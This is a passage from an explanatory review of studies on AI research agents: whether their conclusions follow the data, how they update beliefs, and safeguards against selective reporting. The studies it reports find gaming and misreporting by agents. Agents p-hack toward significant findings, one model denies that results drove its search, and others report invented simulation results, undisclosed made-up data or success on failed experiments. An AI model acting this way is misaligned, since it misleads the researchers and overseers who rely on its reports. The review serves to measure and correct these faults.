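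Ríos-García and colleagues also compared two scaffolds, the software that passes instructions, tool calls and results to and from a model. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation and the language model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. They conclude that better scaffolds can't fix the models' reasoning and that developers will have to change how they train models. But both scaffolds were minimal, and the percentages describe task success, not how the agents used evidence.

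Researchers also started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier run. In procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to help. In tasks that involved identifying molecules and ions, early steps barely helped, and agents that inherited nearly all the steps of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. An agent that inherits a mistaken line of reasoning therefore seems unlikely to correct it, even though it can still run more tests.

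### Changing the data to see whether the answer changes

An agent may analyse its data carefully and still take its answer from memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, developed a test for this, using questions about which genes are active in which cells. It works as follows:

1. Choose in advance a statistic that decides the question, such as each gene's average activity in one type of cell minus its average in all others.
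2. Make an intact version of the data by shuffling the rows and renaming the samples. The right answer stays the same.
3. Make a withdrawn version by removing the evidence, for instance by deleting a gene, so that the data no longer decide the question.
4. Make a reversed version by changing the data to support a different answer, for instance by swapping the values of two genes.
5. Recalculate the statistic on every version to confirm that each edit worked.
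6. Run the same agent separately on the original and each edited version, with the same instructions and no access to the web.

The files must not reveal the edits in other ways. During development, one agent discovered a swap because a compressed file still contained an old file name. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the original, through the same program to remove such traces.

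One question was which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. In the original data the answer is PECAM1, and all 16 runs got it right. After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, all 16 still chose it, though three reported that the question couldn't be answered from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing and chose it as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, only five runs switched to PAX7.

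Zhang and Li combine these responses into a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy:

evidence-grounded accuracy = P(right on the original data, and reacts when the evidence is withdrawn, and follows the evidence when it is reversed)

An agent "reacts" if it changes its answer or reports that the data don't support one. In the PECAM1 example, accuracy was 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy was only 3 out of 16. Across all 18 questions, the results were:

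| Model | Right with data | Right with no data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% with the data, 83% without any data and 41% on the stricter measure. Chance variation can't explain the drop, because answers to the intact version matched the original answers 98% of the time, as often as when Zhang and Li ran the agent twice.

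The multiple-choice format accounts for some of the failures. An agent can choose the right gene without any data on it by ruling out the other three as markers of other cells. In real research, nobody supplies a list that is sure to contain the right answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs where evidence had been withdrawn and in none of the runs with the original data. Any loop could offer its agent the same option.

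Reversed data are a clearer test because they support a definite answer. Claude agents gave the answer supported by the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

A sensible scientist might also refuse to follow reversed data. In one case, Zhang and Li altered the data by moving the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the retina's rod cells, from rods to cones. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the conflict, decided that the RHO column was probably mislabelled, and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology. This was a good diagnosis, since the data had been tampered with.

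A rough calculation supports it. Suppose an agent thinks that "rods" is 1,000 times as likely as "cones" before it sees the data, and that 1% of data files have such a mix-up. Data that point to cones should then reduce the odds from 1,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which still favours rods. (These numbers are invented.)

But this defence applies to only some of the runs. In most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions, which they followed in 67% of runs. An agent that explains away only the results it didn't expect will catch some real labelling errors, but it will also dismiss real discoveries.

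To find out whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude models' average results changed like this:

| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Right with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

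With four options, guessing would give about 25%, so the codes removed nearly all the useful prior knowledge. The agents could still analyse the data almost as well as before, and they now followed the data even when it was reversed. This is strong evidence that they could read the data all along but had often let prior knowledge override it. The codes also removed other clues that come with the names, so prior knowledge may not be the only cause.

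A laboratory can use the same method by hiding the names of samples and variables until the agent has finished its analysis. The method lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on these questions. It would also prevent the agent from spotting a mislabelled column, so it would be useful to run a second analysis with the real names after recording the first conclusion.

An AI agent's conclusions need to follow the data, but they can do so and still be wrong. Zhang and Li also used four artificial genetics problems, where the models had little prior knowledge to rely on. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an effect at 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the two groups, the true value became −2.40 and the model's estimate became −1.87. The estimate changed sign with the data, as it should have, but was too small in magnitude both times.

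### Why one run cannot settle the question

Zhang and Li argue that nobody can tell from a single run whether an agent's answer depends on the data. Two agents could produce the same complete log from the same data and reach the right answer, even though only one of them would change its answer if the data were reversed. Anyone who sees only that log has to give both agents the same grade.

The argument correctly rules out certainty, but there can still be evidence of whether an agent's conclusion followed the data. A log showing that the agent never opened the data file strongly suggests that it didn't. It also helps to ask the agent how well the data support its answer. Among the runs with reversed data, 84% of those that followed the data claimed full support, compared with 13% of those that kept the original answer. A convincing log, however, is weak evidence that the agent followed the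 data. Opus 5.5 appeared to analyze the original data carefully when answering the PECAM1 question, yet all three of its runs kept the same answer after the data were swapped.

Language models that grade logs had the same difficulty. When they had the original answer but weren't told that the data had been reversed, they scored runs that ignored the reversal above runs that followed it almost nine times out of ten. After Zhang and Li told the graders that an answer must follow from the agent's own analysis, a Claude grader ranked the runs correctly 83% of the time, and a GPT grader 73%.

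A team can reverse the result an agent sees by editing the file that passes from the instrument to the agent. In the dye experiment, it could swap the readings of two mixtures and see whether the agent changed its next recipe. The team should do this in a separate copy of the project so the false readings never reach the real record.

The main difficulty is knowing which response is right. Of the 193 questions in the collection that Zhang and Li used, only 22 could be answered with a single statistic from the supplied data. They dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answer. The test is therefore better suited to narrow questions within a project, such as which of two samples has more of a compound, than to a broad theory. With only 18 questions, the percentages are also rough. For Opus 5.5, the 95% confidence interval for how often it followed reversed data runs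 from 39% to 80%.

All 18 questions came from published studies, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. On a new question, the models would have less prior knowledge to draw on and might behave more as they did with the coded names. But a loop also accumulates conclusions, and after 50 rounds the early ones could compete with new data as textbook knowledge did here. Zhang and Li didn't test this.

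### Whether better models would solve the problem

Some of these failures may well be temporary. Larger models and models with reasoning generally did better at the number game, and the oldest model in these studies, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the best evidence of progress. It tested whether language models update their beliefs by the right amount.

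The standard for this is Bayes' rule:

P(H | data) = P(H) × P(data | H) / P(data)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the new data, and P(data | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 20%, and a test gives a result that has a 60% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The new probability is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%. A second result of the same kind would raise it to 90%.

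Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names. They told the model the starting probabilities and exactly how likely each result was for each class. The model chose experiments, saw the results and stated new probabilities, which the researchers compared with the exact answer.

Without reasoning, all five models tested updated badly. After the last experiment, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal agent did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and one, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal agent throughout.

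In a harder version, no simple formula gave the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported invented results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the exact answer. So the agent in a loop should have tools for such calculations, and the loop should check that any simulation the agent reports really ran.

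As in the experiment on coded gene names, these models followed the evidence when they had no competing knowledge of the subject. Filbry and colleagues also gave their models the starting probabilities and the likelihoods, the two inputs that are hardest to get in real research.

A correct calculation can still give a wrong answer if the likelihoods are wrong. In the example above, suppose the result actually has a 50% chance of occurring when the hypothesis is false, because another explanation predicts it nearly as well. The probability of the hypothesis should then rise only from 20% to 23%, not to 60%. The A-Lab faced this problem with its tin, antimony and lead compound, and better arithmetic wouldn't have helped if the program had never considered the known alternative.

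Zhang and Li's results also give little reason to expect that stronger models will rely less on memory, and a model that knows more has more remembered answers to use. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every original question correctly and had the lowest. With so few agents, the negative relation between the two measures isn't statistically significant. Haiku's lead also came partly from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence disappeared but didn't report that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%, though the order remained much the same.

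Choosing good experiments may also remain difficult. In Cang's test, even the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol did worse at this than random sampling. Better models with code tools can probably avoid most arithmetic errors when updating on evidence. There is much weaker evidence that they will choose good experiments or trust surprising data over what they remember.

### Keeping an explicit record of beliefs

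Filbry and colleagues also found that when they asked a model related questions in separate chats, its probabilities often contradicted one another. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. In nearly every comparison, the models' answers broke basic rules like this one in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions were in one chat, the failure rate dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. In a system with several agents, a proposer and a tester that run in separate chats could therefore rely on incompatible probabilities without any sign of it. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping a written record of beliefs that carries over between chats.

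Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built such a record, called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Each hypothesis gets an entry with a prediction that the agent can test, the agent's current probability that the hypothesis is true, and the earlier hypotheses it grew out of. The software enforces several rules:

- The agent can change a probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving a reason.
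- Evidence from a calculation counts only if the agent certifies that the method and the result are sound.
- A hypothesis becomes "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. If the agent can't test it further, it has to shelve it and explain why.
- Nobody can delete or overwrite an earlier entry.

They tried it with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces prefers, and why. The record makes it easy to see how the agent revised its probabilities. In one run, it lowered the probability of a textbook explanation from 0.50 to 0.14 after contrary evidence, and raised that of another hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests.

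A comparison agent made and revised plans but had no such record. It spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The lack of updates is weak evidence of a difference between the agents, because the analysis counted certain uses of the protocol's tools as belief updates, and the planning agent didn't have those tools. The experiment had only three runs of each agent and didn't compare their accuracy, so it shows that an agent will use the record, but not that doing so improves its conclusions.

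Takahara and Mizoguchi also acknowledge a weakness in the record, which is that the agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Across the three research questions, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Those hypotheses may have deserved their high starting values, since many of them built on earlier tests, or the agent may have tested them too gently. An auditor can use the record to investigate. For example, if ten independent hypotheses each start at 0.8 and the probabilities are accurate, there is only about an 11% chance that all ten are true.

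In a stricter version, the agent could estimate before each test how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false. Software could then apply Bayes' rule, and a reviewer could question the two estimates instead of a single unexplained number.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such records improve results. Its scaffold, EpiCompass, requires each hypothesis to be a program that makes predictions. After every experiment, it compares all the hypotheses with all the results so far, marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral, and has the model update its beliefs. It also asks for four candidates whenever the agent proposes a hypothesis. Before accepting a final answer, it shows the agent the whole record and lets it reconsider.

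They compared it with a simple scaffold on simulated discovery tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| | Simple scaffold | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct physical laws | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Correct laws for enzyme reactions | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| Runs that made claims their data didn't support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Runs that noticed a conflict but didn't revise | 15.7% | 9.5% |

The last two rows come from 243 runs on the physics tasks. These results suggest that Ríos-García and colleagues were too pessimistic about scaffolds, having compared only two simple ones. The belief updates were responsible for only part of the improvement. When Yu and colleagues removed only that part of the scaffold, accuracy fell by 11.1 percentage points on the enzyme tasks and by 3.2 on the physics tasks. Better predictions also didn't always come with better explanations. On a third set of tasks, about the motion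 of simulated particles, EpiCompass cut the prediction error of Gemini 3.7 Flash to a tenth, but the score for its written explanations fell from 0.539 to 0.506.

EpiCompass can recheck every hypothesis automatically because each one is a program. When a hypothesis is written in ordinary language, a person or another model has to decide whether a result contradicts it, so a laboratory would benefit from stating hypotheses as numerical predictions where possible.

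A belief record can help a team choose which result to reverse when it tests an agent with reversed data. It doesn't replace that test, because an agent could decide on an answer first and attach the evidence afterwards. The team could take a hypothesis that the agent rates at 0.9, find the result that raised its probability most, reverse that result in a copy of the project and restart the agent from there. If the probability still rises to 0.9, either the remaining evidence was enough or the agent's confidence never depended on the data.

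## Preventing the loop from reporting only its best-looking result

An agent can interpret every result correctly and still mislead its readers if it analyses the data in many ways and reports only the analysis that came out best. This is selective reporting. One analysis of pure noise has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. The chance that at least one of k independent analyses does so is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which rises quickly:

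| Independent analyses of pure noise | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | Typical smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.034 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.007 |
| 300 | almost 100% | 0.002 |

A p-value of 0.002 is much weaker evidence if it is the lowest from hundreds of analyses, even though 300 overlapping analyses of the same data are less likely to produce one that low by chance than 300 independent ones. A reader who sees only the final report can't tell how many analyses were run.

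Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often current agents report a significant effect where none exists. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two times. They asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

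Testing each of the 18 outcomes once and reporting the best would give a false finding about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent, so most of the agents probably searched further, for example among subgroups. When Opus, Sonnet and Sol counted their own tests, the median count was between 312 and 378.

### Four suspected faults in two AI scientists

Machine-learning researchers usually guard against selective reporting with a test set, which they should use only once, after choosing their method using separate validation data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines whether two open-source AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow such rules.

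They invented a task that the language models could not have met in training. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether to accept it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to develop a method that learns to sort the strings correctly. Luo and colleagues looked for four faults:

| Suspected fault | How they tested for it | What they found |
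|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | Offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked for four | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any. For The AI Scientist v2, 47% of choices were easy datasets when it could see earlier best scores, and 18% when it couldn't |
| Peeking at test data | Flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70% | No peeking, but seven of 40 runs used only part of the data or made up new data, sometimes without saying so in the paper |
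| Reporting only the flattering score | Defined two equally valid scores, then corrupted the test labels so that one looked worse | No sign of it, though the order in which the prompt listed the scores affected the choice |
| Choosing results by their test scores | Reversed the test scores of competing experiments | Both systems did this |

The undisclosed data let The AI Scientist v2 report 100% accuracy in three runs where the flipped labels should have limited it to 70% or 80%.

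To test for the last fault, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that chose by validation score would have made the same choices as before.

| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
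|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

It is reasonable to prefer the method that scores best on test data, but reporting that score as if it hadn't been used to choose the method overstates its accuracy. The size of the overstatement depends on the number of test examples and candidates. Suppose 100 methods each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 test examples, the best score will be about 3 percentage points too high. On 10,000 examples, it will be about 1 point too high with 100 candidates and half a point with five. A loop that compares hundreds of variants on a small test set is therefore at much greater risk of reporting an inflated score than the projects in this experiment, which had 10,000 test examples.

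The study covered only two systems, with models from 2025 or earlier. The fault is also in the software's design as much as in the models, because both systems showed test scores to the component that picked the winner. A developer can remove it by hiding those scores until the choice is final. (Luo and colleagues also found such faults easier to detect from a system's logs and code than from its paper.)

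### From estimates to verdicts

An agent can also report all its numbers but interpret them selectively. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave two agents survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, concluded in 2 of 20 runs that the data supported this hypothesis. When the researchers told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it found support in 18 of 20 runs. For Codex, running GPT-5.5, the count rose only from 3 to 5.

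For Claude Code, the change came almost entirely after it had made its estimates:

| Claude Code, 20 runs each | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for support |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | 19% | 26% |
| Plans that included a rule for reaching a verdict | 11 | 8 |
| Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |
| Verdicts that the data supported the hypothesis | 2 | 18 |

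The small rise in the first row could be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the new verdicts mainly to runs whose plans left out a rule for what would count as support. A typical rule required at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. This can't be the whole explanation, because only 12 plans lacked a rule, so at least six of the 18 supporting verdicts came from the eight runs that had one. With the ordinary prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Most of these eight runs seem to have either ignored their rule or loosened it after the results were in.

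Claude Code was following an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this unprompted. When the researchers only told the agents that they *believed* immigration reduces support, the verdicts barely changed. But a developer might accidentally include a similar instruction in a loop, for instance by telling an agent to "build the strongest case" for the current hypothesis. A simple safeguard is to write the decision rule as code before the analysis starts and let that code produce the verdict.

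Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a cruder version of the problem. They tried four times to produce a machine-learning paper with six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Claude Code to run the experiments. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at a conference for AI-written research, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

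The agents repeatedly reported success when an experiment had plainly failed. One system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method it was supposed to improve on, performed 95% below published results. In the project that succeeded, some degenerate output went unnoticed until a person checked. Drafts described modest work as "the first ever paper" on its subject, and the researchers had to tone down the claims.

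Trehan and Chopra traced part of this to the evaluating agent, which read summaries written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. If the first agent played down a failure, the next one could not easily see it. They recommend evaluating the raw output. They ran most of the ideas only once and didn't count how often each problem occurred, so their report is a useful list of things to check but can't show how common the problems are. The accepted paper they describe is a counterexample, since it reported that a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training did not work well.

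### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can be rerun to see what it would have reported if the data had come out differently. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value.

Suppose an agent chooses an analysis and reports a p-value of u. If there is no effect, and someone had fixed that analysis in advance, the chance of a p-value this small would be exactly u. But the agent chose the analysis after looking at the data, so the relevant question is how often it would get such a small p-value *when it chooses this analysis*. Bayes' rule gives:

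P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

With no effect, P(p ≤ u) is u, so:

corrected p-value = u × λ, where λ = P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

The factor λ measures how much more likely the agent is to choose the analysis when its result looks at least as favourable as it did in the real data. If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

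The researchers estimate λ in five steps:

1. Run the agent on the full data and save the code for the analysis it reports.
2. Draw many random subsamples, for example a tenth of the participants each.
3. Run the saved code on every subsample. Put those with a p-value of u or less in a "favourable" group and the others in a second group.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.
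5. Combine the two rates, a₁ for the favourable group and a₀ for the other, to get P(chosen) = u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀.

Running the saved code takes much less compute than replaying the agent, so sorting the subsamples first avoids using nearly all the replays on unfavourable ones.

In an invented example, the reported p-value is 0.03, and fresh agents choose the same analysis in 24% of favourable subsamples and 9.57% of the others. P(chosen) is then 0.03 × 0.24 + 0.97 × 0.0957 = 0.10, and λ is 0.24/0.10 = 2.4. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072, which is above 0.05.

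In a real example, researchers told GPT-6-Luna that it was preparing a brief for a pro-immigration think tank and asked for its most compelling finding on immigration and welfare. The model tried six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.0123. In its log, it described the search as a "breadth check" and denied that the results had driven it. But fresh copies of the model chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The resulting correction factor of 2.42 raised the p-value to 0.0299, so the finding remained statistically significant.

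### How well the replay correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-6-Luna, using simulated trials and data from three published studies in which they had made sure the treatment had no effect. They counted a result as significant only if its p-value stayed below 0.05 after allowing for the limited number of replays.

| Share of results that were significant | Agent's own p-value | After replay correction | Test fixed in advance |
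|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, simulated data | 98.0% | 5.1% | about 5% by design |
| No effect, data from real studies | 97.1% | 5.9% | about 5% by design |
| Moderate real effect, simulated | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Larger real effect, simulated | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removes nearly all the excess false findings, but it also misses real effects that a planned test would have found. In the simulated data without an effect, it typically multiplied the p-value by 19, so a reported p-value would have to be below about 0.0026 to stay under 0.05 after correction.

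The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The prompt and other background information must not depend on the data under analysis.
- The p-value would be accurate if someone had fixed the analysis in advance.
- The participants, or other units, are independent of one another, and each subsample is a small part of the data.
- The agent favours good-looking results at least as strongly on the subsamples as on the full data.
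- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets, no replay chose it again, and the result then counts as not significant.
- The agent's code and its description of the analysis are accurate, and it can tell whether two analyses are the same.

The first and third are difficult for a closed loop. If an agent has already explored a dataset and its notes from that exploration are in the prompt, replaying only the last step will miss the earlier selection. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the measurements are not independent. The correction would suit a batch of experiments that the loop planned together and analysed afterwards. It also requires many replays, 640 for each result in the first row of the table. The subsamples have to look genuine too, because agents in early trials noticed when the description of the data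 gave the wrong number of participants.

One reason to measure λ for each task is that the same agent can behave differently on different tasks. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of almost exactly 1. It declined to lead with the most striking of about 30 results because that "would overstate the evidence". But it reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna had a λ of 1.72, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043.

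### Why agents' own corrections fall short

An easier approach is to have the agent count its tests and adjust for them. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This works if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing the data, but an agent counts only the tests it ran and leaves out those it would have run if the data had been different.

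GPT-6.1-Sol listed 26 analyses of the minimum-wage data, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction gave 0.053. When the researchers shuffled the data and ran Sol 200 more times, it listed between 12 and 1,252 tests, so the size of the adjustment depended heavily on the run. Sol's corrections also discarded real effects, keeping only 30 of the findings from 49 simulated datasets that had a real effect and where Sol reported the same analysis. A correction based on how Sol selected that analysis kept 39.

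The agents also tended to put their corrections where few readers would see them. In the simulated trials with no effect, the agents never gave the corrected p-value as their headline result, and it appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding.

### Comparing the replay correction with older safeguards

Four other methods deal with the same problem in different ways. In a loop that never stops, each of them eventually runs into a limit:

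| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it costs in an endless loop |
|---|---|---|
| Replay correction | Choosing an analysis because it looks good | Hundreds of agent runs for each reported result |
| Preregistration | Changing the hypothesis or analysis after seeing the data | Little computing, but an ever longer register that someone has to check |
| Untouched test data | Mistaking a lucky fit for a real pattern | New data for every claim |
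| Reusable holdout | Gradually fitting ideas to the test data | A limited number of failed checks before it needs new data |
| E-values | Stopping when the evidence happens to look strong | Stronger evidence for each claim |

### Preregistration and Registered Reports

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before they start a simulation or laboratory test. Preregistration means extra paperwork for a person, but an agent can do it with one automated request. The repository would also preserve the failed hypotheses that journals leave out.

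A register helps only if readers look at all of it. If a loop registers 1,000 false hypotheses and tests each one as registered at the 0.05 level, about 50 will pass, and every one of those will have been preregistered. A report should therefore list the number of hypotheses the loop registered as well as the ones that passed.

Agents may also fail to follow their plans. In the immigration study, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many analyses as it had planned, while human teams ran 1.8 times as many. When drawing its conclusions, it also dropped verdict rules that it had written into its own plans. Registering the finished analysis code, including the verdict rule, leaves less room for such departures than registering a description of the analysis. The software should also record when the agent first opened the data, since a plan written afterwards offers no protection.

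The best-known evidence from human research comes from Registered Reports, which journals review and agree to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Honest reporting could hardly produce 96%, because if studies detect 80% of real effects, only 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true.

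However, not all of the gap comes from less selective reporting. Researchers chose whether to use Registered Reports, and they may have used them for hypotheses they doubted. Many of the Registered Reports were also replications of earlier work. The format combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so the comparison can't show how much a plan would achieve alone. A research loop could copy the promise as well, by automatically publishing the result of every registered test.

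### Test data and the reusable holdout

Unlike a social scientist with a fixed survey, a self-driving laboratory can generate new test data. For each claim, it can freeze the analysis code, run a new batch of experiments and report the result whatever it is.

With a fixed dataset, the usual method is to hold back part of it, which makes real effects harder to detect. A planned test that finds an effect 79% of the time with all the data would find it about 50% of the time with half. The replay correction found the moderate effect 49.5% of the time, so in that case the two methods would miss the effect about equally often. Holding back half the data needs no replays, but the agent has to choose its analysis using only the other half.

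Reusing the same test data weakens the protection it provides, even if the agent never sees the data directly, because each answer reveals something about which ideas fit that particular sample. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable holdout that limits how much each answer reveals. The agent can explore the training data freely, but only a separate program can read the holdout. The program compares the agent's results on the two sets. If they are close, it only confirms the agent's result. If they differ by too much, it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

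One of their arguments is that short answers help by limiting how many different claims the agent might make next. Suppose a claim fixed in advance has at most a one-in-a-million chance of misleading us on the holdout. After k yes-or-no answers, the agent could have seen any of 2ᵏ different sets of answers, and it might have made a different next claim after each. The chance that its next claim misleads us is therefore at most 2ᵏ in a million, which is about 0.1% after ten answers.

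After 100 answers, this limit would be useless. But if the program stops after the second "no", there are only 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible sets of answers, depending on which checks failed, and the chance of being misled is still about 0.5%. An expected "yes" reveals very little, so it is mainly the "no" answers that use up the holdout's protection.

Dwork and colleagues' main method can handle a number of checks that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size. A loop whose ideas mostly fail will reach the limit on failed checks fastest. The program then has to refuse further checks until the team provides new data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as serious and offers an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers and accepts a wider range of hypotheses.

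The guarantee also assumes that the holdout and training data come from the same source and that each example is independent. The method therefore can't detect an instrument's constant offset or show that a result applies under new conditions. It fails if the agent can open the holdout file, so the file should be on a machine that the agent can't access.

### E-values and POPPER

A loop that keeps collecting data can also mislead by stopping when the results happen to look good. If it recalculates an ordinary p-value after each batch and stops as soon as the value falls below 0.05, it will eventually find an "effect" in pure noise. E-values allow a loop to check the evidence any number of times without this problem.

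An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most one dollar. The loop can put its winnings into the next bet, so it multiplies the e-values from successive experiments. It can stop and claim an effect when the product reaches 20, because the chance of that ever happening if there is no effect is at most 5%.

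Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. One agent designs an experiment that tests a consequence of the hypothesis, and another carries it out and reports a p-value. The software converts the p-value into an e-value with this formula:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

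With κ = ½, this is 0.5/√p. In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins involved physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity rise and fall with that of related genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
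| Do variants that affect the gene also affect the pathway? | none obtained | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of the gene affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The published final total is correct only if the third test, which gave no p-value, also counted as 0.5. Unsuccessful tests reduce the total, so the agent can't improve its case by running many weak experiments and leaving out the failures. The drawback is that each claim needs stronger evidence. A single experiment would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach a total of 20, and two equally strong experiments would each need 0.0125.

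The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and a language model can break each of them. The first is that if the main hypothesis is false, every consequence the agent tests is also false. The second test above may not satisfy this, because ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes could both be more active in tissues with many immune cells even if neither affects the other. POPPER has a language model check that each test is relevant, but the checker could make the same mistake as the designer.

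The second assumption is that the agent chooses each test without having seen the data it will use, either during the loop or in training. This is hard to ensure with public databases, because the model may have been trained on papers about them. If the agent tries several analyses within one round and keeps only the smallest p-value, the resulting e-value will also be too large, and multiplying it with other e-values will make the error worse.

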